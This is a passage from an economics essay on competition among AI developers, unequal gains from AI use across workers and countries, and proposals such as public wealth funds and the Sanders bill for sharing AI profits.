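| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | SpaceX |

The estimates are too rough for outsiders to be sure which company was ahead; the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5. Still, the largest developer appears to have had only about three times as much computing power as the fifth largest, a smaller gap than one would expect in a market close to monopoly.

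The greater worry is that some AI developers depend on competitors for computing power. Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, and has begun to rent from SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI computing power, while the rest serves cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. If computing power became decisive, Google could shift more of it to its own laboratory and leave less for the companies that rent from it.

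So far, cloud companies have had good reasons to keep renting chips to their AI rivals. If a cloud company turned away Anthropic, it would lose one of its largest customers to a competitor. That protection depends on several cloud companies having chips to spare, so it weakens in a shortage.

The sums involved make it hard for anyone else to become an owner. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies made capital investments of $400 billion in 2025, and it cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone now expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion this year, which exceeds that forecast. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026,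 roughly 7% of what those four companies expect to spend.

Analysts expect the investment to keep growing. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese companies will together invest $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

Heavy investment can be a sign of competition, since four companies that each build data centres will have more capacity, and probably lower prices, than one company would. But few other companies can raise that much money. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a January assessment for the European think tank cep, concludes that computing power is still the most significant bottleneck for competition.

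### Can a company that loses money be earning rents?

Frontier developers lose money overall, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. That seems hard to reconcile with the claim that these companies earn rents.

The losses rule out large rents today for these developers as a group, but the developers could still have market power. A firm has market power if it can charge well above the cost of serving its customers, and it can still lose money if it spends more than that margin on research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and developing models, so a large part of its spending is for products it has yet to sell.

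The price gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of the margin closed-model companies earn on serving customers. Competition among hosts should keep the price of an open model close to the cost of running it. In Demirer and colleagues' most careful comparison, an open model costs 87% less than a closed one with the same score. If the closed model costs no more to run, 87 cents of each dollar its customers pay goes towards research, other overheads and profit. The true margin is probably smaller, because closed models may be larger and more expensive to run, and it will differ a lot between companies.

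These losses are consistent with two futures. Rivals may keep matching each other, so that developers have to spend whatever they earn on the next model and never make large profits. Or developers may be accepting losses now because each hopes to be among the few survivors, as the digital platforms did in Korinek and Vipra's comparison. Investors who value OpenAI at over a trillion dollars seem to expect something closer to the second, though they could be wrong.

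Some of the monopoly profits may also be going to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so much of their spending goes to cloud companies and, through them, to chipmakers. Examining only the accounts of model developers could miss these profits.

### Measurements that would show lasting market power

Economists have not yet agreed on how to measure competition in AI, and the OECD held a workshop on this in April 2026 (programme in the OECD's *Competition in the AI landscape*, 2026). Market shares alone are a poor guide because a company can hold a large share for a few months and then lose it. Evidence from several years would show more clearly whether a company has lasting power.

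The most direct measure of market power would be a developer's profit after research costs. Margins that widened for several years while the developer's prices stayed well above the cost of inference would be strong evidence of it. High margins that lasted only until a rival released its next model would not be strong evidence, because developers are supposed to fund innovation with the profits from a temporary lead.

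Turnover among companies is more informative than turnover among models. If the lead keeps passing between the same three or four developers, they may be competing hard, but the market is closed to newcomers. If a new company reached the frontier with a closed model and stayed there, that would be good evidence that the market is contestable. If several current leaders dropped out and nobody replaced them, that would be evidence that it is not.

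Among businesses that bought models through Microsoft, the share using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those businesses still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing work between suppliers. On OpenRouter, a host that cut its price by 10% gained only slightly more than 10% in use in the short run, although other hosts were often selling the same model. If even these customers are slow to switch for a lower price, a developer could probably raise its prices somewhat without losing many customers. A better test would follow customers for a year or two after a leading developer raised its prices or worsened its terms.

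The key measure for open-weight models is how far they lag behind closed models. If that lag grew from four months to more than a year, closed developers would face much less pressure on their prices, particularly if it grew in the tasks for which customers pay most.

The terms on which cloud companies supply computing power would be better evidence of market power than the share of chips each company owns. Signs of market power would include charging independent developers more than customers who pose no competitive threat, giving the cloud companies' own laboratories new chips months earlier, or refusing to renew a rival's contract. Researchers can't compare these terms because the contracts are confidential, but competition authorities can generally order companies to hand them over.

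## Does access bring equal gains? Evidence on workers, firms and countries

Prices and market shares show who can buy AI, but not how much they benefit from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw this distinction when they argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, not just to the opportunity to benefit. "Access" here means using a model, whether through a free chatbot account or a paid service that runs AI agents all day.

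### Two early experiments with opposite results

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers at a company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies based on each customer chat, and workers could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare workers who already had it with colleagues who did not yet have it.

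A 2023 working paper found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for new and low-skilled workers, but did little for the most skilled. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, adds that customers were more satisfied and fewer workers quit. The less skilled workers also began to write more like highly skilled ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on the best workers' methods.

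Otis, Clarke and colleagues found a different pattern in a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). They randomly chose who would get a business adviser powered by GPT-4, and could not detect any average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If a weak business earned $100 a week and a strong one $200, changes of that size would widen the gap between them from $100 to about $140.

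The weaker entrepreneurs did not ask worse questions or get worse advice. What differed was which pieces of advice they chose to carry out.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they measured different things. The call-centre study measured output per hour, but a worker who solves a third more problems an hour does not necessarily earn a third more. The Kenyan entrepreneurs owned their businesses, so they kept any gains and bore any losses.

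### Missing skill and judgement

AI narrows gaps when it supplies a skill that some people lack. Suppose a novice's replies to customers score 40 out of 100, an expert's score 80, and the AI's suggestions score 70. If the novice copies the suggestions and the expert ignores them, the novice rises to 70 and the expert stays at 80, so the gap falls from 40 points to 10.

Business advice is different because the owner has to choose among suggestions of mixed quality. Suppose some of the adviser's ideas would add $100 to profits and others would lose $100. If an owner picks a good idea with probability p, the average gain in dollars is

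100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100.

An owner who chooses well 70% of the time gains $40 per idea, while one who chooses well 40% of the time loses $20 and would be better off without the adviser.

The speed of feedback also matters. A support worker usually learns within minutes whether a reply solved the problem, but a shopkeeper who cuts prices on an AI's advice may not know for months whether the cut was a mistake.

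Better models should reduce the harm to weaker businesses, because fewer of their suggestions will be bad. The owner's judgement will probably still matter, because the same discount can save one shop and ruin another, and owners often know things about their customers that are missing from the model's input.

### What newer studies add

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found more mixed results than the call centre study. AI improved the way staff dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the routines of the best performers. A gap between workers can therefore narrow partly because the best performers do worse.

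Chatbots may also save little working time on average. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly an hour a week. With savings this small, differences between workers would hardly change anyone's income, but the study predates the spread of AI agents.

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from Anthropic, which sells them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff also produced more code per person and closed more sales. Individual employees' output rose after they adopted new tools, so better hiring does not fully explain the improvement. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and employees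 may have adopted the tools when they had the most work to do.

At Anthropic, human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers now value autonomy and judgement more and technical expertise less, and junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring.

This could widen the gap between experienced workers and beginners even if both gain. Suppose an expert writes one report an hour and a beginner writes one every two hours. If agents do the writing and people only check it, each report takes the expert 10 minutes and the beginner 30. The expert then finishes six reports an hour and the beginner two, so the expert's lead grows from twofold to threefold. If agents became reliable enough to need no checking, this advantage would disappear, and output would depend mostly on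 how many agents a person could pay for.

Users' expectations fit this picture. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used the model. Early-career workers gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could do, and they worried most about losing their jobs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, but people who already feel secure may also be more willing to delegate. The sample was far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

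Experience with AI may become a source of inequality. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes an earlier Anthropic report, which warned that early adopters' advantages could reinforce themselves if skill at using AI grows with practice. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) suggests that the workers most at risk may be those competing with colleagues who have learned to use AI, rather than those competing directly with AI. Both arguments support giving people early access, training and time to practise. But neither shows that late starters could never catch up, and newer models may be easier to use well.

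### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in each country from anonymous data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The table's second-quarter figures come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The other figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The "Global North" roughly means the richer countries and the "Global South" the poorer ones.

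| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft says the gap in AI use between the North and South is widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has barely changed, because use has grown at nearly the same rate in both. If this continues, the gap in points will keep widening until the North has no new users left to add.

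Much of the gap in AI use between North and South reflects differences in internet access rather than the actions of AI companies. Microsoft cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that 90.1% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7% in the South. If everyone who uses AI is online, about 31% of internet users in the North used it in the first quarter, against 23% in the South. The North's rate is therefore 30% higher among internet users, compared with 79% higher across the whole population. Public money for networks and electricity could therefore widen access more than money for another model.

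National wealth doesn't fully explain differences in AI use between countries. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, ranked only 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI. The figure was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai news report. Some of the estimates are rough because data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

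The differences are larger for Claude. In 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that a country with 1% higher income per head tended to use Claude 0.7% more. On that pattern, a country with ten times the income per head would use it about five times as much.

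Use of Claude has since become slightly more concentrated. The Decoder reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in Anthropic's previous report. These figures exclude people who use other models, and someone who can't afford Claude may be satisfied with a free alternative.

Such data show who uses AI, but not whether its use makes rich countries richer relative to poor ones. A *Financial Times* headline said Anthropic had warned that rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the company's research does not really support this claim. To support it, researchers would need to know how much each country's output rises when its people use AI more.

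There are large gaps within countries too. Anthropic found that Washington, D.C., used Claude 3.8 times as much as expected for its population, slightly ahead of Utah. In a Microsoft survey described in Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026), 32% of India's AI users used agents for multi-step work, twice the global average. India therefore seems to have a relatively small group of intensive AI users, while most of its people do not use AI at all.

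Language is another barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text to train models on. This holds even after adjusting for income and internet access.

Japan's recent experience suggests that better models can help. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored about 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-4o scored 80% and 89%. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of Japanese people using AI grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, one of the fastest rises in the world. Microsoft thinks the models' better Japanese contributed, but it also cites new national policies and a wider choice of AI products, so the effect of language alone is uncertain.

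A model's replies can also be hard to follow even when it is fluent in the user's language. Anthropic estimates that understanding Claude's replies takes about one more year of education than understanding users' questions. Part of this difference may be because people type short, informal questions and Claude answers in polished prose.

### A free account and a budget for agents

Microsoft's figures, like OpenAI's count of weekly users, do not measure how much AI each person uses. Groups with equal numbers of accounts could therefore get very unequal amounts of work from AI.

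Anthropic's June report matched each work conversation with Claude to the occupation that usually does that kind of task, then ranked the occupations by pay. Conversations about the best-paid third of work used 2.07 times as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. Nearly all of the difference came from Claude writing 34% more in each turn and the conversations having 53% more turns.

The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens. Anthropic also classified tasks rather than people, so a low-paid worker who asks for help with a marketing plan would appear in the data as a marketing manager.

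Price limits access most for the poorest people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite World Bank figures showing that one in ten people live on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, or about $90 a month. A $20 subscription would take more than a fifth of that, and OpenAI's $500 plan costs over five times their monthly income. Free access is the only realistic option for these people, if they have a phone and a connection.

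Intensive use can cost more than it saves, even for people with a steady income. Suppose an agent service costs $200 a month everywhere and saves a worker 20 hours. The employer gains only if an hour of the worker's time costs more than $10. An employer in San Francisco who pays $60 an hour saves $1,200 in wages, while one in Lagos who pays $3 an hour saves $60, less than the subscription price. At a uniform world price, employers will adopt labour-saving agents first where labour is expensive, even if the agents work equally well everywhere. Cheap open-weight models could change this calculation for tasks they do well enough.

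Companies are also tying price more closely to use. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that Microsoft is preparing to turn on usage-based billing by default for some services in its Copilot assistant for businesses. The number of Copilot customers paying for credits this way grew by more than 75% in one quarter. Charging by use can help a small firm that needs an agent only occasionally, but it removes the main attraction of a flat subscription, which is that people can experiment without worrying about the bill. Employees of a well-funded company can still experiment at their employer's expense, while students, the unemployed and the self-employed usually have to pay.

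For anyone designing a public service, this means that the size of the allowance matters as much as the number of people who qualify.

### What users gain, and how economists measure it

Economists measure consumers' gains by consumer surplus, the most they would pay for something minus its price. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $10, and someone who would pay up to $15 for a free chatbot has a surplus of $15. Ordinary economic statistics record the $20 subscription but neither surplus, so they can miss much of the value of free services.

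Researchers can estimate the consumer surplus from a free service by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson used this approach to put the surplus from generative AI in the United States at $97 billion in 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts it at $172 billion a year by early 2026, which would be about $500 per person if divided equally. Nordhaus's historical estimate, discussed earlier, also suggests that users receive most of the benefit of new technology.

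These totals are a poor measure of equality, because one person with a surplus of $1,000 and nine with none produce the same total as ten people with $100 each. A survey may also count a private advantage as a gain to society. Suppose ten people apply for one job and all use AI to improve their applications. Each might demand $50 to give up AI for a month, because the other nine would still have it. The surveyed surplus would be $500, even though only one of them can get the job with or without AI.

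### Employees' share of national income

Consumer surplus also excludes the income people lose because of AI. Those losses might show up in the labour share, the part of national income that employees receive. The *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. This puts 2026 on course to be the first year with the share below half since records began in 1929.

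The sums involved are large compared with the estimated benefit to users. US gross domestic income is over $30 trillion a year, so one percentage point is more than $300 billion, nearly twice the latest estimate of consumer surplus. The two figures should not be subtracted from each other, because consumer surplus is not part of national income and free access to a chatbot does little to compensate someone who has lost a salary.

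A fall in the labour share is not enough to show that AI is replacing workers. The share had already fallen from nearly 60% around 1970 to little more than half before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Economists have blamed the decline on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms, among other things, and these causes persisted after AI arrived.

Employees' share of a country's income can also fall while their pay rises. Suppose the country's income is $100 and employees receive $50. If income grows to $104 and pay to $51.50, employees receive 3% more, but their share falls from 50% to 49.5%.

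The labour share also depends on how statisticians define income. Gross domestic income includes the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so building more data centres reduces the labour share even if nobody loses a job. Gross domestic income also includes taxes on production and imports, so higher tariffs can lower the share. AI may therefore be contributing to the fall through investment and chipmakers' profits without yet having much effect on wages.

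A better test compares workers who are heavily exposed to AI with similar workers who are not. Programming is one of the most exposed occupations, yet Microsoft reports that the number of US software developers rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million. In March 2026 the number was about 4% higher than a year earlier. If AI halves the cost of writing software and customers respond by ordering three times as much, developers have more work than before.

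A growing total could still hide losses for beginners. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hires would be good evidence that AI is closing off entry-level jobs only if the same shift appeared at many other companies, and more strongly in jobs exposed to AI than in others. Researchers could also follow individual workers' pay for several years. If novices produce more with AI but their wages don't rise, the gains are going to employers or customers.

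## Sharing the profits instead of the model

Some people think a share of AI's profits matters more than being able to use it, because free use of a chatbot does not replace a lost salary. "Access" here mostly means that share, though some schemes also give the public votes on how companies run their models.

In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels argues for spreading ownership so that everyone's savings grow with AI companies, as rich people's already do. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares.

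### What a worker gets from each scheme

Suppose a translator earned $40,000 a year until AI made translation almost free. Free use of a model that would otherwise cost $20 a month saves the translator $240 a year. The model may help the translator learn a new trade, but it can't bring back the old one, because the translator's former clients have it too.

| What the translator receives | Example | What happens if AI becomes more profitable | Main weakness |
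|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid from taxes | $12,000 a year | Nothing, unless legislators raise the payment | Later legislators can cut it |
| A share of ownership | $147 a year | The payment grows | The payment shrinks if profits do |
| A share of computing power | Whatever the allowance sells for | It depends on the price of computing | The price may fall |
| Free use | $240 a year in savings | Nothing | It doesn't pay the rent |

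The figure of $147 is based on the public owning 10% of companies that together earn $500 billion a year and pay it all out. The public's share would be $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. If profits grew tenfold, the payment would rise to $1,470, which is still a small fraction of the translator's old salary.

Paying every US adult $12,000 a year would cost roughly $3.2 trillion. A 10% stake would raise that much only if the companies made $32 trillion in annual profits, about as much as the entire US economy produces. The magazine Prospect makes a similar comparison with total American pay, which was almost $12 trillion in 2024. Public ownership can replace lost wages only if the stake, the profits or both are far larger than in this example.

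### How the schemes raise money

OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI. The fund would pay its returns directly to citizens, however little wealth they start with. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund.

Sam Altman has suggested a way to do this elsewhere, as Gardels recounts. Companies above a certain valuation would pay an annual tax, in shares, worth 2.5% of their market value. If they paid with new shares and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 22% of each company after 10 years and half after 28. Even a loss-making company could pay in shares. But citizens would receive no money until the companies paid dividends or the fund sold some of its holdings.

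**Taxes on capital** could replace taxes on wages, which pay for much of America's Social Security system. The insurer described earlier pays a worker $100 to process a batch of claims, and a 15% tax on that wage raises $15. If a monopolist charges $95 for its model to do the work, and running the model costs it $20, the wage tax raises nothing, but a 20% tax on the developer's $75 profit raises the same $15. If competition pushes the price down to $20, the developer has no profit to tax.

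OpenAI's paper recommends higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest people, corporate taxes on lasting returns from AI, and taxes related to automated labour. It also recommends rewarding companies that keep and retrain their workers. A tax on automated labour could raise money even when profits are low, because it applies to the work itself. However, officials would have to decide what counts as automated labour, since older software such as spreadsheets also replaced clerks. The tax would also discourage automation that makes goods cheaper.

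Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits for the common good if they become enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose the company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. With world output at $110 trillion, the promise would take effect at $1.1 trillion, more than any company has earned in a year. If the company made a profit of $1.6 trillion, it would give away $100 billion.

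Companies may be willing to make such a promise because profits on that scale seem unlikely, so it costs them little today. For the same reason, it might never pay out. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four AI companies have huge revenues but profits of only $100 billion each, so none of them would owe anything.

In 2024 Altman also suggested giving everyone a **share of computing power**, a slice of a future model's capacity that they could use, sell or donate. If the translator gets 10 million tokens a month and the price is $2 per million, selling them brings in $20. If the price falls by 80%, they sell for only $4, although they can still do as much work as before. If chips become scarce, the allowance becomes more valuable. The scheme therefore protects people against being unable to afford AI, but it is an unreliable substitute for wages.

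### The bill and the talks of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies became a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones and give them to a public fund. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

The bill covers any company with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, large AI models or advanced robotics. The fund would therefore also own a half share in the suppliers that model developers may be passing their profits to. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the revenue threshold would probably cover many firms besides the leaders, and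 that government directors would create perverse incentives.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. The payment would not be automatic, though, because under the bill Congress would have to approve the spending and divide it between direct payments and needs such as housing and health care.

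It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in dividends for it to collect $350 billion. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest this year, and several leading AI developers make no profit.

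Payments would also vary with share prices and Congress's decisions. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund for decades, and according to the bill, the payment fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office answers that if AI companies lose value, the losses would fall on them and not on the federal government. That is true in that the government would not have paid for the shares, but a household that relied on the payment would still lose income.

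A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, so the public would gain a say in how companies run AI as well as a share of the returns. The two aims can conflict. For example, a director may be right to delay a dangerous model even though the delay reduces the next year's dividend.

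Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance of becoming law while Republicans control Congress. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about the 50% stake when they met.

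OpenAI has discussed a much smaller stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* describes a plan in which every leading American developer would give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or $125 per American. At the 5% payout rate in Sanders's bill, that stake would pay each American about $6 a year. The talks were at a very early stage in July.

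President Trump also favours government stakes, but wants them to be voluntary. The American Action Forum reports that his administration had already taken shares in more than a dozen companies in other industries. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion. Any such stake creates the conflict of interest described earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that this conflict would extend to decisions on whether to restrict OpenAI's models. The objection is strongest against a small stake with no votes, because it would create the conflict without giving the public control.

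A public stake also does not ensure that AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Policymakers would still need to agree on how the fund should invest, manage risk and use its income (Fortune, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's plan connects payment to harm more directly, through a fund paid for by the companies driving AI. The fund would aim to strengthen the foundations of American innovation, which Kelly says include education and infrastructure (Office of Sen. Kelly).

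### How capable AI would have to be

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks when AI could fund paying every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about 11% of GDP. In Nayebi's model, machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Better AI makes the machines more productive, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks they can do or create new jobs.

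| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| b | Cost of the payment as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Share of AI income, after costs, that the public captures through taxes or ownership | 0.145 now; 0.33 after reform |
| c | Share of AI income spent on running AI and following the rules | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another | 0.66 |
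| A | General level of productivity | 1.07 |
| κ | Value of machines and other capital, divided by yearly GDP | 3.28 |
| γ | How productive AI makes the automated tasks, where 1 means no improvement on earlier automation | What the model solves for |

Let R be the income from automated tasks as a share of GDP. The payment is affordable when

Θ(1 − c)R ≥ b.

In the model, R depends on how capable AI is:

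R = (γα)^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ).

Putting the two together gives the least capable AI that could fund the payment:

γ ≥ (1/α) × (b / [Θ(1 − c)])^σ × (Aκ)^(1 − σ).

If the public captures a third of AI income, it receives 0.33 × 0.40, or 13.2 cents of each dollar that automated tasks earn. To pay out 11% of GDP, it needs R, the share of GDP that automated tasks earn, to reach 0.11 / 0.132, or 0.83. That is 5.9 times the starting level of about 0.14, when γ is 1. Since R rises faster than γ, γ has to reach only 3.2, which means AI must make automated tasks 3.2 times as productive.

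If the public captures only 14.5%, Nayebi's estimate of current American taxation, the formula gives 5.6, but that result is impossible within the model. The public would get 5.8 cents of each dollar that automated tasks earn, so those tasks would have to earn 190% of GDP, more than the whole economy. In this model, current taxes could raise at most 5.8% of GDP, however capable AI became. With these costs, the public has to capture at least 27.5%.

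This strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion, that governments can't simply wait for better AI to pay for itself. It also fits Nayebi's finding that moving from low to moderate capture matters most. Going from a third to full public ownership would lower the required γ only from 3.2 to about 1.6. Nayebi considers a payment of 5% of GDP as well, which current taxes could fund if γ reached 3.3.

In the case with one-third capture, people's work earns 17% of GDP, compared with 86% when γ is 1. Automated tasks earn the other 83%. A payment of 11% of GDP would replace about a sixth of the share that workers had lost. They could still be better off if GDP had grown enough, but the payment alone would not ensure it.

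The model also assumes that capturing a third of AI income has no effect on investment. Nayebi calls this income "AI rents", but it includes the ordinary return people need to invest in chips and machines, as well as rent in the narrower sense of profit above that return. Taxing all of it would discourage more investment than taxing only the rent. Nayebi accepts that policymakers need to study those effects separately and says the model does not identify the best tax rate.

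### Why monopoly makes the payment easier to fund

Nayebi extends the model to markets with only a few firms. Let θ be the sum of the firms' squared market shares, and ε a measure of how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. Market power then creates extra profit equal to θ/ε of GDP, and the payment is affordable when

Θ(1 − c)(R + θ/ε) ≥ b.

With four equal firms, θ is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If ε is 1, as Nayebi assumes, the extra profit is 25% of GDP. With one-third capture, R then needs to reach only 0.58 instead of 0.83, and the required γ falls from 3.2 to about 2.6. With ten equal firms, the extra profit is 10% of GDP, so most of the effect disappears once a market has several competitors.

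The exact numbers are not very reliable. For a single firm, the formula gives extra profit equal to all of GDP, because it applies one industry's markup to the whole economy. The direction of the effect is more believable, since larger profits give a government more to tax.

Even with a share of the profits, the public can be worse off under a monopoly than under competition. In the insurer's case, a monopolist charges $95 for work that costs $20. If the public captures a third of the $75 profit, it receives $25, but customers have paid $75 more than they would have under competition. The other $50 goes to shareholders. There is a further loss because customers who can't afford the higher price go without. The poorest people might still gain if they receive the payment and buy little AI, but a government could help them at lower cost by allowing competition and taxing something else.

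Nayebi draws a similar lesson but stresses that the economic model leaves out benefits to consumers, innovation, workers' bargaining power and democratic accountability. Governments that make AI markets more competitive should also strengthen their tax systems and other public claims. Otherwise they may lower prices but leave themselves with too little revenue to help people like the translator.

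### If profits shrink, or companies break their promises

Competition may leave AI companies with too little profit for any of these schemes to share. A public wealth fund would also own companies that use AI, but they compete too, so they may pass on their savings to customers. Customers gain from low prices, but these help the translator only with things AI makes cheaper, which may not include housing. If profits stay low, governments could raise money from a broad tax on spending, or from taxes on owners of things that remain scarce, such as land.

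Voluntary promises to share profits are unreliable because a company has the most reason to break them when keeping them would cost the most. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake in the company instead. A Windfall Clause would be safer as a contract that outsiders could enforce in court. Giving away shares in advance is safer still, because the company can't later decide to keep them.

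Companies can also avoid tax by moving their profits abroad. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from American customers but pays $8 billion in royalties to a sister company in a tax haven. A 21% tax on the remaining $2 billion raises $420 million, or about 4% of what the developer earned. Nayebi recommends better reporting of such payments, taxes on money that leaves the country and agreements between governments on minimum tax rates. Public shares in the parent company are harder to avoid, because they carry a claim on profits wherever the company reports them.

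Sanders's bill also includes a rule meant to stop companies from leaving. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the tax authorities would still treat it as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business remained in the United States. A company with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. The rule also would not apply to founders who start their next company abroad.

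### People outside the country that owns the fund

A national fund pays only its own country's citizens, although people in many countries supplied the knowledge, data and labour that went into AI. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's paper focuses mostly on the United States, though the paper says that solutions must eventually be global. If the $50 billion from the earlier example were split equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $6 a year. That is too little to replace anyone's wages, but the total could pay for a large programme in the poorest countries.

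Nayebi argues that a country's ability to tax an AI company doesn't give it the only rightful claim to the profits. Other governments could claim a share by taxing payments to foreign suppliers. In the earlier example, hospitals in a country without developers pay $100 million a year for AI, of which $60 million is rent. A 10% tax on the payment would keep $10 million in the country, unless the developer raised its price to compensate. Governments could also agree to divide a company's worldwide taxable profits in proportion to its sales to customers in each country. If a company earned $10 billion and made 5% of its sales in one country, that country could tax $500 million of the profit, wherever the company had reported it.

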